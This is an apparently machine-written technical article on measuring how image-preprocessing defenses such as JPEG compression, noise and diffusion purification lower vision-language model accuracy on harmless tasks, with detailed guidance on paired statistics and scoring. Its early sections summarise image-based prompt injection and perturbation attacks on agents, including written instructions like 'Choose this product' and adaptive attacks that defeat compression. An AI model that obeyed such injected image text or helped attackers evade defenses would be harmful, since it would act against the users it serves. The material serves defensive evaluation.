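# Measuring what image-preprocessing defenses cost vision-language models on benign tasks

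## Why images are altered before a model reads them, and what can be lost

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read receipts, answer questions about charts and, when the model drives an agent, operate a browser by choosing where to click on screenshots. Some of the images come from strangers and can carry an attack. A preprocessing defense tries to weaken such attacks by altering every image, or every suspicious one, before the model reads it. It may shrink the image, compress it, add noise or rebuild it with a generative model. Harmless images are altered too, and if this blurs the digits on a receipt, the user gets a wrong total even though there was no attack.

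### From file to answer

Images can change before they reach the model even without a defense. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to its Claude models, describes a grid of 28-by-28-pixel patches, each of which uses one visual token (a token is the unit in which a language model counts its input). Each model limits the number of tokens and the length of the image's longer edge, and the service normally shrinks images that exceed either limit. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 by 1520 pixels and needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Claude models before version 4.7 allow only 1,568, so the service shrinks the page to 924 by 1307 pixels, about three quarters of the original pixel count. Later models allow 4,784 tokens and receive the page at full size.

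A 4K image (3840 by 2160 pixels) loses more. Under the lower ceiling, it shrinks to 1456 by 819 pixels, which reduces lettering 20 pixels tall to less than 8. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail. For its model gpt-6-astra, the lowest level fits the whole image into 512 by 512 pixels. OpenAI recommends the level that keeps the original dimensions for reading text, finding small objects and operating computers.

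A neural network called a vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers that summarize what each patch shows. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a widely used family of open models that combine a vision encoder, a small network that merges each 2 × 2 group of vectors into one, and a language model. The patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 3,136 patches and, after merging, 784 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long texts given to models as images, reports the same token count for an image of this size. Each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which can hold several small letters. In the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the vectors then enter the language model's context like those of any other token, and the model generates its answer from the picture and question together (*A failure of Imagination*,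 2026).

A language model receives only the encoded image, so it cannot use information lost before the encoder. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) proved this strictly for ordinary resizing. Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, so some differences cancel. For example, averaging neighboring pixels with values 100 and 140 gives 120 in either order. The researchers used such cancellations to build pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but are identical to the last bit when they reach the model. Every model therefore averages exactly 50% on such a pair, however long it reasons. Their method could produce pairs for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined. These images were constructed, so the result doesn't show how often a real invoice loses a digit this way.

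A preprocessing defense adds another lossy step to this chain. Anthropic already warns developers that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, and that compressing an image several times is especially harmful.

### Two threats, of which preprocessing addresses one

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides image-based attacks into two kinds. In a perturbation-based attack, the attacker searches for small changes to many pixel values that together push the model toward a chosen output, while a person still sees almost the same picture. The other kind uses plainly visible content, such as a written instruction.

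*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested both pixel perturbations and written instructions in a mock web shop. An agent had to pick one of five products, and the attacker controlled a single product photo. With the photo untouched, the agent picked that product 20.7% of the time, close to chance. A perturbation that changed no color value by more than 8 steps out of 255 raised the figure to 83.7%, averaged over four open models. Writing "Choose this product" across the photo instead raised it to 35.5%. Computing the perturbation requires access to the target model or a closely related one, while writing on the photo does not. Against two proprietary models, perturbed photos did little better than clean ones.

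Attacks that use legible instructions can succeed far more often than that 35.5%. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of 306 test cases in which web pages display malicious instructions, reports success rates of up to 51% against agents that operate a whole computer and up to 100% against agents that operate a browser. In *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, Willison (2023) explained that such attacks are hard to stop because models are useful for following instructions, and they follow them in whatever form they arrive.

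Words in an image can mislead a model even when they give no instructions. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside sticky notes bearing an unrelated word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points across 99 models that match images to labels. Among models that answer in text, the loss varied widely: 2.7 points for GPT-4o, 8.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 58.6 for a small LLaVA model.

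Preprocessing is mainly a defense against perturbations, which depend on fairly exact pixel values that compression or noise can disturb. A written instruction survives any treatment that leaves writing readable. A filter strong enough to hide "Choose this product" would also hide a price printed at the same size, which the user may have asked for. A robustness figure for perturbations is therefore not evidence that a defense works against written instructions.

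### The defenses and where they came from

The transformations fall into a few families. Downscaling reduces the number of pixels. Compression, usually JPEG, discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Bit-depth reduction rounds color values to a coarser scale, for example from 256 levels per channel to 8. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Additive noise shifts every pixel by a random amount and is meant to mask the attacker's changes. Diffusion purification also adds noise, then reconstructs a clean picture with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise.

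Researchers devised most of these methods for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Cihang Xie and colleagues, on randomization as a defense, for the signal-processing methods, and a 2022 paper by Weili Nie and colleagues for DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction to classifiers too, and reports that attackers later got around defenses of this kind on both classifiers and MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model.

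Preprocessing defenses remain attractive because they require no change to a model's parameters or architecture. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, groups input purification with the training-free defenses for this reason. A company that rents a model through an API cannot retrain it, but it can compress every uploaded image and keep doing so when it switches to another model.

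The main alternative to preprocessing is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. This requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computing, and Zhu and colleagues object that the model tends to resist only the attacks used in training. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) adds that gains from hardening the vision encoder often don't fully carry over to the vision-language model built on it. Preprocessing can also be slow. JPEG compression takes almost no time, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their own diffusion-based defense noticeably delays each image.

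### Why the cost was easy to miss

Classification is a weak test of image quality. A photograph of a dog that has been shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, compressed and made grainy still plainly shows a dog, because the evidence for "dog" is spread over thousands of pixels. Other tasks depend on small details. Losing one decimal point can change a price, a serial number is wrong if an 8 has become a 3, and an agent that misses a small button by a few pixels clicks on something else.

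*VALD* (2026), a defense that compares a model's responses to several altered copies of an image, assumes that genuine content stays the same under "content-preserving transformations". That assumption is safe for a dog in a photo, but for small print, one would need to measure whether JPEG compression at a given quality preserves the content.

Lin and colleagues use the term "classifier-input assumption" for the older view that an input is a fixed-resolution image with evidence spread all over it. They contrast this with inputs that have a decisive element, a part of the image on which the correct answer or action depends. Their test page is a web shop with five product cards, and each product photo covers about 6% of the page. When they blanked the photo of the product the user had asked for, the agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When they blanked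 a different product's photo instead, accuracy was 93.5%. A defense could therefore leave nine tenths of such a page intact and still make the agent fail the task, while an average measure of image quality would barely change.

### Cost, protection and the terms for them

A defense's clean cost is the undefended baseline's score minus the score with the defense, measured using the same model, prompts and unattacked images. In the web shop of Lin and colleagues, the undefended agent chose correctly on 93.0% of clean pages. With a diffusion purifier applied to the images first, it chose correctly on 90.0%, a clean cost of 3.0 points. Clean cost is negative when the defense improves the score. When differences are this small, the uncertainty of the estimate matters as much as the estimate.

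The perturbation budget is the most an attacker may change any pixel, as a fraction of the range from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets a color value of 120 move between 112 and 128. Seip and Hein report budgets of 8/255 to 16/255 in earlier attacks on vision-language models and agents, and 1/255 to 8/255 in work on classifiers and multimodal foundation models. Lin and colleagues also test 64/255, a change anyone can see, though the people who checked their perturbed product photos still recognized the products. A defense that works at 8/255 may fail at 64/255, so protection figures measured at different budgets are not comparable. This kind of budget does not apply to written instructions.

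Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output, and robust accuracy is the share on which the model still gives the correct answer. The two need not add up to 100%. If the user wants product A and the attacker is pushing product B, the agent may choose C, so the attack fails but the answer is still wrong. Suppose a defense made every picture in a five-product shop unrecognizable. The agent would have to guess, and attack success would drop to about 20%, roughly the rate Seip and Hein found with no attack. Robust accuracy would also be about 20%, and only that figure would reveal the damage to the pictures.

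In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defense and optimizes against it. Defenses can be much less effective against such attacks. In tests by Lin and colleagues, robust accuracy with JPEG compression at quality 60 was 40.0% against attackers unaware of the compression and 8.3% against attackers who optimized through it.

### Two ways to go wrong

A deployer can adopt a defense because its harm to benign tasks was not reported. *Grounding-Driven Attack* reports that DiffPure lowered average attack success over eight models from 43.25% to 25.83%, and that JPEG lowered it to 29.39%. On clean images, it offers only a remark that JPEG "may impact clean image quality". These figures favor DiffPure but leave out its effect on clean images. When Zhu and colleagues ran DiffPure on clean images, the semantic-similarity score for captions by the model LLaVA-1.5 fell from 95.13 to 79.48.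 That is a large loss on captioning, a task that does not usually depend on reading small text.

A clean score is not enough to judge a defense, because the setting that produced it may barely protect the model. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) found that JPEG at quality 75, a light blur and moderate noise preserved at least 89.3% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. Settings harsh enough to suppress the attack substantially also reduced clean performance considerably. Pairing the clean score from a mild setting with the protection from a harsh one therefore describes a defense that neither setting provides.

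The opposite mistake is to reject a defense after overestimating how much it lowers performance. Lin and colleagues tested a diffusion purifier named Divide-and-Conquer on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. The purifier's official pipeline first shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels, and it lowered the score by 35.7 points. When the same purifier ran on overlapping tiles of the image at native resolution, the pixel dimensions at which the image arrives, the loss was 4.0 points with a majority vote over twenty random runs, or 10.8 with an average over four. Most of the 35.7-point loss therefore came from the shrinking, which purification does not require. A deployer who saw only the first figure would reasonably reject the purifier for any work that involves reading, and would wrongly blame the purification for most of the loss.

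## Measuring clean cost on paired examples

A measured clean cost of 3 points may be a real loss or the result of chance in the choice of questions. To tell which, the tester runs each image-question pair with and without the defense and compares the two scores for each pair.

Let d be the baseline score minus the defended score on one question. The clean cost is the mean of d over all n questions, which equals the difference between the two overall scores. Pairing doesn't change this estimate, but it makes it more precise, because hard questions tend to be hard in both runs and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error (SE) of a paired difference as the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of n. The SE is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions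 would give. A 95% interval extends 1.96 SEs either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

If answers are simply right or wrong, d is 1 when the defense breaks a correct answer, −1 when it repairs a wrong one and 0 otherwise. With b the share of all questions broken and c the share repaired, the clean cost is b − c, and

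SE = √(((b + c) − (b − c)²) / n)

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the same variance for language models that engineers have modified to run more efficiently. As here, the problem is to test a model with a change that should be harmless against the unchanged model.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each about a different image. The undefended model answers 800 correctly. With the defense, the model gets 60 of those 800 wrong but correctly answers 30 of the 200 it had missed.

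| | Correct with defense | Wrong with defense |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without defense** | 740 | 60 |
| **Wrong without defense** | 30 | 170 |

The clean cost is 6% − 3% = 3.0 points. The standard error is √((0.09 − 0.0009) / 1,000), or 0.94 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.15 to 4.85 points.

A tester who kept only the two totals, 80% and 77%, would have to treat the runs as independent. The standard error would then be √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 1,000), or 1.84 points, and the interval would run from −0.6 to 6.6. Because that interval includes zero, the tester couldn't rule out noise even if the loss were real. Independent runs would need almost four times as many questions to produce an interval as narrow as the paired one.

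Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point takes 1.96² × 0.0891 / 0.01², or about 3,400 questions. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many questions. The calculation needs values for b and c, which a pilot run of a few hundred questions can supply.

Two defenses with the same clean cost can have different intervals. On 200 clean web-shop pages, Lin and colleagues measured a clean cost of 3.0 points for both JPEG at quality 60 and the faster version of their tiled diffusion purifier. The interval was 1.0 to 5.5 for JPEG and −0.3 to 6.5 for the purifier, whose effect varied more from page to page.

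### Broken and repaired answers

In the worked example, the score falls by 3 points, but 9% of the answers change, 60 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The 30 corrected answers don't help a user whose receipt is among the 60 that the model now gets wrong. Reports of clean cost should therefore also give the share of answers that changed in each direction.

The net change in score can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared language models' test results before and after compressing the models themselves. Over 1,707 comparisons, the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 12%, more than five times the median change in score. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the original and compressed models got different questions right.

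Some answers change between runs even without a defense. When Kübler and colleagues reran the language model Llama 3.1 8B with an identical command, 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, although the overall score moved by 0.02 points. Different software or hardware raised the share to as much as 2.8%. The cause is rounding error, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. If an undefended rerun flips 2% of answers, a defense that flips 3% has changed little beyond what a rerun would.

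Testing only the questions that the baseline answered correctly inflates the clean cost. Lin and colleagues reasonably use this filter when they attack held-out pages, since an attack cannot spoil an answer that was already wrong. On clean images, however, the filter removes every answer that the defense could repair. The worked example would shrink to 800 questions with 60 broken, and the apparent clean cost would rise from 3.0 to 7.5 points. Even rerunning the baseline would appear to lower accuracy, because some of its correct answers were lucky.

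### Testing for a drop

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the defense had no net effect, the two kinds of change would be equally likely. In the example, 60 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong. Ninety tosses of a fair coin give 60 or more heads about once in a thousand tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the loss.

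Kübler and colleagues recommend this one-sided, exact version of the test for detecting degradation. With about 25,000 questions, it detected a 0.79-point loss in a version of Llama that stored some intermediate results at lower precision. A result this lopsided would occur by chance about 2 times in 100,000. A rule of thumb that ignores losses below 2 points would have missed the loss.

For benchmarks that give partial credit, the standard error based on the standard deviation of d still works, but McNemar's test does not apply directly. Kübler and colleagues instead use a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often chance alone produces a loss as large as the observed one.

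Another general method is the paired bootstrap. From the 1,000 questions, a program draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two scores together. It computes the clean cost for this sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Lin and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but it helps with more complicated quantities. For example, when Lin and colleagues compare a purifier with the best of several low-compute defenses, they choose the best one again in each resample, so the interval includes the uncertainty about which defense is best.

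*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested two vision models on 171 medical exam questions with the correct picture, with no picture, and with a picture from another question. It compared these conditions using McNemar's exact test and used a paired bootstrap to compute an interval for each difference.

### Several questions about one image

These formulas assume that each question adds independent information. If a test asks four questions about one receipt and compression makes the receipt illegible, the model may get all four wrong. The effective sample is then smaller than the number of questions. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models on blurred, noisy, compressed and shrunken images, uses 591 questions from the benchmark MMBench that cover only 149 images.

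The usual measure of this effect is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per image and ρ is the correlation between results on the same image. For clean cost, ρ is the correlation between the differences d, not between the raw scores. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the worked example covered 250 images, four to each, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 1.9, the standard error would grow from 0.94 to 1.30 points, and the interval would widen to about 0.45 to 5.55.

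A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between questions about the same image. For each image, the tester sums the deviations of its d values from the overall mean, then squares that sum. The tester then adds the squares across images, takes the square root, and divides by n to get the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. A bootstrap can make the same correction by resampling whole images with all their questions.

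Images can also be related. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) resamples whole scenes because questions in its test set can come from the same driving scene. For scanned pages, the equivalent unit would be the document, since its pages share fonts and print quality.

Neither correction is reliable with only a handful of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time for sets of 100 school mathematics problems made from 10 templates. Resampling whole templates raised this to only 85%. Avoiding the problem is simpler. *VTC-AUDIT* (2026) does this by taking 500 different images from each of four benchmarks and asking one question about each.

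### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

Suppose the tester in the worked example had used only 100 questions, with 6 broken and 3 repaired. The clean cost would still be 3.0 points, but the 95% interval would run from about −2.9 to 8.9, and the one-sided McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25, far from significant. The tester could truthfully report "no significant drop" even though the data were compatible with a loss of almost 9 points. The smaller the test, the easier it is to get this result. *Visual Question Answering in Mobile AI Assistants* (Vanhuynegem, 2026) reports "no detectable accuracy loss" for JPEG at quality 85, and the weight of that finding depends on how small a loss the experiment could have detected.

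An equivalence test assumes that the loss is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing results, the deployer chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, and a defense passes if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used this procedure for changes that make language models faster, with a margin of 0.3 on a seven-point quality scale.

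The 90% interval in the worked example runs from about 1.45 to 4.55 points, so the defense fails with a margin of 2 points but passes with a margin of 5, even though its loss is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in Korean and English, similarly reports differences between the languages that were significant under McNemar's test for four models, but all four differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside a margin of 10. No statistical method can determine whether 5 or 10 points is tolerable, because that depends on the task, and an error rate that is acceptable for photo captions may be too high for invoices.

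A deployer who would welcome an improvement needs only the upper half of the test, which is called a non-inferiority test. The defense passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin.

Testers have to set the margin before seeing the data, or they can choose one just wide enough for the defense to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) computes such margins after the fact and calls them "exclusion bounds" because they show only which effects the data rule out. One of its bounds is so wide that the result counts as inconclusive. Setting a margin first is rare, at least for compressed language models. Singh examined 16 published claims that such a model was as good as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

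Singh also gives a formula for planning the size of a test:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (b + c) / margin²

With 9% of answers changing and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 1,390 questions. If the true loss is zero, a test of this size has an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points. Singh applies the formula to the two-sided test, where it is too optimistic because the chance of passing on both sides is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% chance and raises the requirement to about 1,930 questions. Testing a defense with a true loss of 1 point takes about four times as many questions as testing one with no loss, because a 1-point loss is only half as far from the margin.

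A benchmark's difficulty does not reliably predict how many questions are needed. In Singh's data, the general-knowledge test MMLU required 2,164 questions, while the harder science test GPQA required only 749. Compressing a model typically changed 14% of the answers on MMLU and under 5% on GPQA. A pilot should therefore use the same task and defense as the final test.

### Many settings

Testers usually try more than one setting. Suppose they test 20 harmless settings separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one setting looked harmful. Tests on the same images are not independent, so the true figure differs, but testing many settings still raises the chance of a false alarm.

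Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The tester sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect) from smallest to largest. With 20 settings, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The loss in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.001, which would fall below the first threshold of 0.0025. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies Holm's correction to every comparison, including those that a tester might prefer not to report. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the settings flagged as harmful.

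The setting with the lowest measured cost among 20 probably owes part of its lead to luck, and correcting the tests does not remove that bias. A tester should therefore choose settings on one set of images and report the cost on another. For each defense, Lin and colleagues chose the readout (the rule that turns several random runs into one answer) by its clean accuracy on a development set. The tiled purifier's cost was 4.0 points on 250 development questions from TextVQA and 5.9 on 1,000 new ones. In the web shop, its cost fell from 3.0 points to 1.0. The intervals overlap in both cases, so chance could explain either change, but only the figures from the new data are free of selection bias. The development and new sets had no images in common, and the new web-shop pages showed different classes of product.

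### The baseline

Researchers should rerun the baseline instead of using a score from the model's published report. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output. The baseline and the defended run should therefore share the model version, prompt, decoding settings and scoring code. They must also cover the same questions. On a public leaderboard, Singh found runs of original and compressed models that had no questions in common.

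Temperature is a decoding setting, and raising it makes a model choose its next word more randomly. Miller advises against lowering it to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behavior and can even make scores vary more from question to question. If users will get the model at a temperature of 1, both runs should use 1.

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tests models on images stored at several JPEG qualities and warns that compression artifacts alone can change the ranking of closely matched models. It recommends a standard quality or a lossless format. A tester who compares original PNG files with noisy images saved as JPEG measures the combined effect of noise and compression. This comparison is appropriate if the deployed defense will also save images as JPEG. Otherwise, both versions should use a lossless format.

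Both versions should also pass through whatever resizing the provider applies. If the service shrinks 4K screenshots, comparing the defended image with a full-size original processed on another system would wrongly attribute the loss from shrinking to the defense. Some models divide an image into tiles according to its dimensions, and *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) constructs pairs of images that differ by a single pixel in height or width but receive different numbers of tiles or tokens. A defense that trims one row of pixels could cause the same change. The tester should therefore record the dimensions and token count of every image in both runs. For noise or JPEG compression, the counts should match, and *VTC-AUDIT* verifies this for every pair. A defense that works by downscaling will reduce them.

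Running the undefended baseline twice shows how much results vary between identical runs. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that five identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.0% accuracy, with the best and worst runs 7.0 points apart. With that much variation, a 3-point difference between one baseline run and one defended run would be weak evidence that the defense lowers accuracy.

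Kaplan uses the second baseline run to check the whole procedure. The expected difference between two undefended runs is zero, so a clear difference points to a fault in the test. Kaplan also found two software defects by running a method that shares much of its code with the methods under test but should leave output quality unchanged. The equivalent for a preprocessing defense is to send images through its code with the alteration switched off. Including a treatment known to do harm, such as heavy blur, can also confirm that the test is able to detect a loss.

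Averaging repeated runs also narrows the interval. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise caused by a model's varying answers from the noise caused by the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first kind, but that is often the larger one in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The tester should average the runs for each question before computing the standard error across questions, because repeated answers to one question don't count as independent questions.

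Using a language model as the grader adds another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of grading model and prompt wording. For captions and other free text, both runs therefore need the same grader and instructions, and a second grader can show whether the measured clean cost depends on the first.

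### Absolute and relative loss

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% is a loss of 3 percentage points, or 3.75% of the original score. It also means 15% more errors, since the error rate rises from 20% to 23%. All three figures are correct, so someone can make the defense look better or worse by choosing which one to report.

Points are the better main figure because they convert directly into failures. A loss of 3 points means a net increase of 3 failures per 100 requests. The relative loss is useful when baselines differ widely. Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 lost 15.7 points, or 16%, when it captioned images altered by DiffPure. Lin and colleagues cite results in which DiffPure lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 37.1 to 20.9. That loss is nearly the same in points, 16.2, but it is 44% of the baseline accuracy. Giving the baseline score beside the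 clean cost lets a reader work out either figure.

Neither measure accounts for guessing. On questions with two possible answers, a model that guesses scores about 50%. If a defense lowers accuracy from 60% to 55%, the clean cost is 5 points and the relative loss is about 8%, but the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

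## Choosing tasks and scores that register the damage

Pairing measures a defense's effect on clean performance more precisely, but it cannot reveal damage that the questions don't test. If a defense blurs the name on a street sign, the score on a question about whether the photo shows a street will not drop. The loss appears only if a question depends on the name and the score falls when the model gets the name wrong.

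### Captions

Captioning benchmarks usually compare a model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced a widely used score for this comparison, also called CIDEr. CIDEr splits captions into n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive words). An n-gram gets more weight if people use it often for this image and less if it appears in captions for many other images, so "Mornington" counts for far more than "a sign". The final score is the average similarity between the model's weighted n-grams and those of each human caption. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which set up a shared test on a large collection of photographs, uses a variant that also penalizes differences in length and limits the credit for repeated words.

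CIDEr can detect a missing word only if the reference captions contain it. *TextCaps* (Sidorov, Hu et al., 2020) estimates that only 2.7% of COCO captions mention text in the image. One TextCaps photograph shows the station name "Mornington Crescent" in a red circle on a tiled wall. If the references all read "a tiled wall with a red circle on it", a caption in the same words would get full marks whether or not the model could read the name.

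Sidorov and colleagues collected captions that people could write only after reading the text in the image. Against these references, a captioning model had a CIDEr score of 89.6 when it received the output of a text-recognition program and 35.1 when it did not. (Good captions can score above 100 on CIDEr.) METEOR, an older word-matching score, fell only from 22.0 to 18.0. With suitable references, CIDEr drops sharply when text is lost, although a defense that spoils an occasional word would lower it far less than removing all the recognized text did.

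Caption length can distort CIDEr even more. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.6 when asked for a brief description and 0.3 when it wrote freely, at about 50 words per caption. Yet a score that compares captions directly with the image rated the long captions slightly higher than the short ones. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on training models to write detailed captions, calls CIDEr "highly unreliable" for that purpose. If a defense makes a model write less, CIDEr could rise while the captions lose information, so testers should request a fixed length and report the average length in both runs.

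A model may also fill gaps in a damaged image with things that are not there. Two common checks look for invented objects. CHAIR counts mentioned objects that are absent from the image, but it recognizes only a fixed list of object types. ALOHa uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption and compares them by meaning with those in the references. If "a man holding a phone" becomes "a man holding a remote control", most of the words still match, but either check should flag the remote control. Neither check penalizes omissions, so the caption "a man" would pass both. A test therefore also needs to measure how much of the reference content the caption covers.

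### Reading text

The usual score for a transcription is the character error rate (CER), which is the edit distance between the model's text and the correct text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's text into the correct text. The word error rate is the same calculation with whole words.

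Suppose an invoice contains 1,500 characters, including a total of 1,482.50. After the image is compressed, the model misreads only the total, as 1,432.50. The edit distance is 1, so the character error rate (CER) is 1/1,500, or about 0.07%, but anyone who pays the invoice from the transcription underpays by 50.

Benchmarks for document question answering often use average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). For each question, it divides the edit distance between the model's answer and the correct one by the length of the longer answer. If this ratio is below 0.5, the answer scores 1 minus the ratio; otherwise it scores 0. ANLS therefore gives partial credit for small spelling errors, but also for wrong digits. If one digit is wrong in an eight-character total, the ratio is 1/8, so the answer scores 0.875 under ANLS and 0 under exact match. If a defense caused this error in every such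 total, the score on clean images would drop by 12.5 points under ANLS and 100 points under exact match.

*OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang et al., 2025) contains 10,000 questions about text in images and uses different scores for different tasks. For questions without listed options, it checks whether the response contains the correct answer if that answer is shorter than five words, and uses ANLS for longer answers. Checking for the answer within the response rightly accepts "The total is 1,482.50" when the answer is "1,482.50". However, a simple search for "15" would also accept "150", and a model that offers two readings gets credit if either is right. For amounts, dates and serial numbers, it is safer to extract the value, strip harmless formatting such as currency signs, and require an exact match.

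An average error rate can also hide invented text. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) compared 17 text-reading systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten reports scanned from microfilm. The vision-language model Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median CER, 1.72%, when it reasoned before answering, but its mean was 11.17% because it occasionally failed badly. DocTR, a conventional text-recognition program, had a higher median (5.74%) but a lower mean (10.23%), so the ranking of the two depends on which average is used.

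Some vision-language models added people to lists of names even where the print was clear. They also replaced the names of people and countries with plausible alternatives. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of them wrote believable words despite instructions to mark unreadable text as illegible. Swapping one name on a long page barely changes the character error rate (CER), and the text still reads smoothly, so nothing alerts the user to the error.

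Gardella and colleagues found these errors by inspection and give no overall rate for them. They did not test defenses, but a defense that makes a line illegible could create the same conditions. They propose marking the names, dates and identifiers on each page and scoring them separately. A test of how much a defense lowers performance on benign tasks could do the same, and count invented entries as well as wrong ones.

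### Seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer about a chart can come from misreading a number or from miscalculating. Testers can tell these failures apart by asking the model to transcribe the numbers as well as answer the question. Suppose two bars are labeled 48 and 63, and the model says their difference is 20. If it transcribes the labels as 43 and 63, it has misread one of them. If it transcribes both correctly, the error is in the arithmetic.

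The two requests should be separate, because writing out the numbers first may help the model calculate. Both should use the same altered image, because if the defense adds random noise, running it again could spoil a different digit.

A wrong transcription does not prove that the digits had vanished from the image. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained simple classifiers on the vectors that a model's vision encoder produces. For LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, these classifiers identified dog breeds and bird species with 90.2% accuracy, while the model's own written answers were right 24.5% of the time. The encoder had captured the distinctions, but the language model did not use them in its answers. If the model reads a label correctly in the undefended run and repeatedly misreads it in the altered image, the alteration caused the failure, wherever in the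 model it arose.

### Open answers graded by a model

Answers such as "the red line overtakes the blue one in March" rarely match a reference word for word, so testers often use another model to grade them, and that model makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If a defense lowers true accuracy from 80% to 70%, measured accuracy falls from 78.0% to 69.5%, a drop of 8.5 points instead of 10. In general, the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

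That formula assumes that the judge errs equally often in both runs, which may be false. Answers about a blurred image may be vaguer or open with a remark about its quality, and a judge may grade such wording more harshly or leniently regardless of content. The judge should therefore not be told which run an answer came from. The tester removes anything that identifies the defense, shuffles the answers from both runs and submits each one separately with the same instructions. Because the wording can still reveal the run, a person should also grade a sample from each run without knowing its source. The tester can use these grades to compare the judge's error rates in the two runs.

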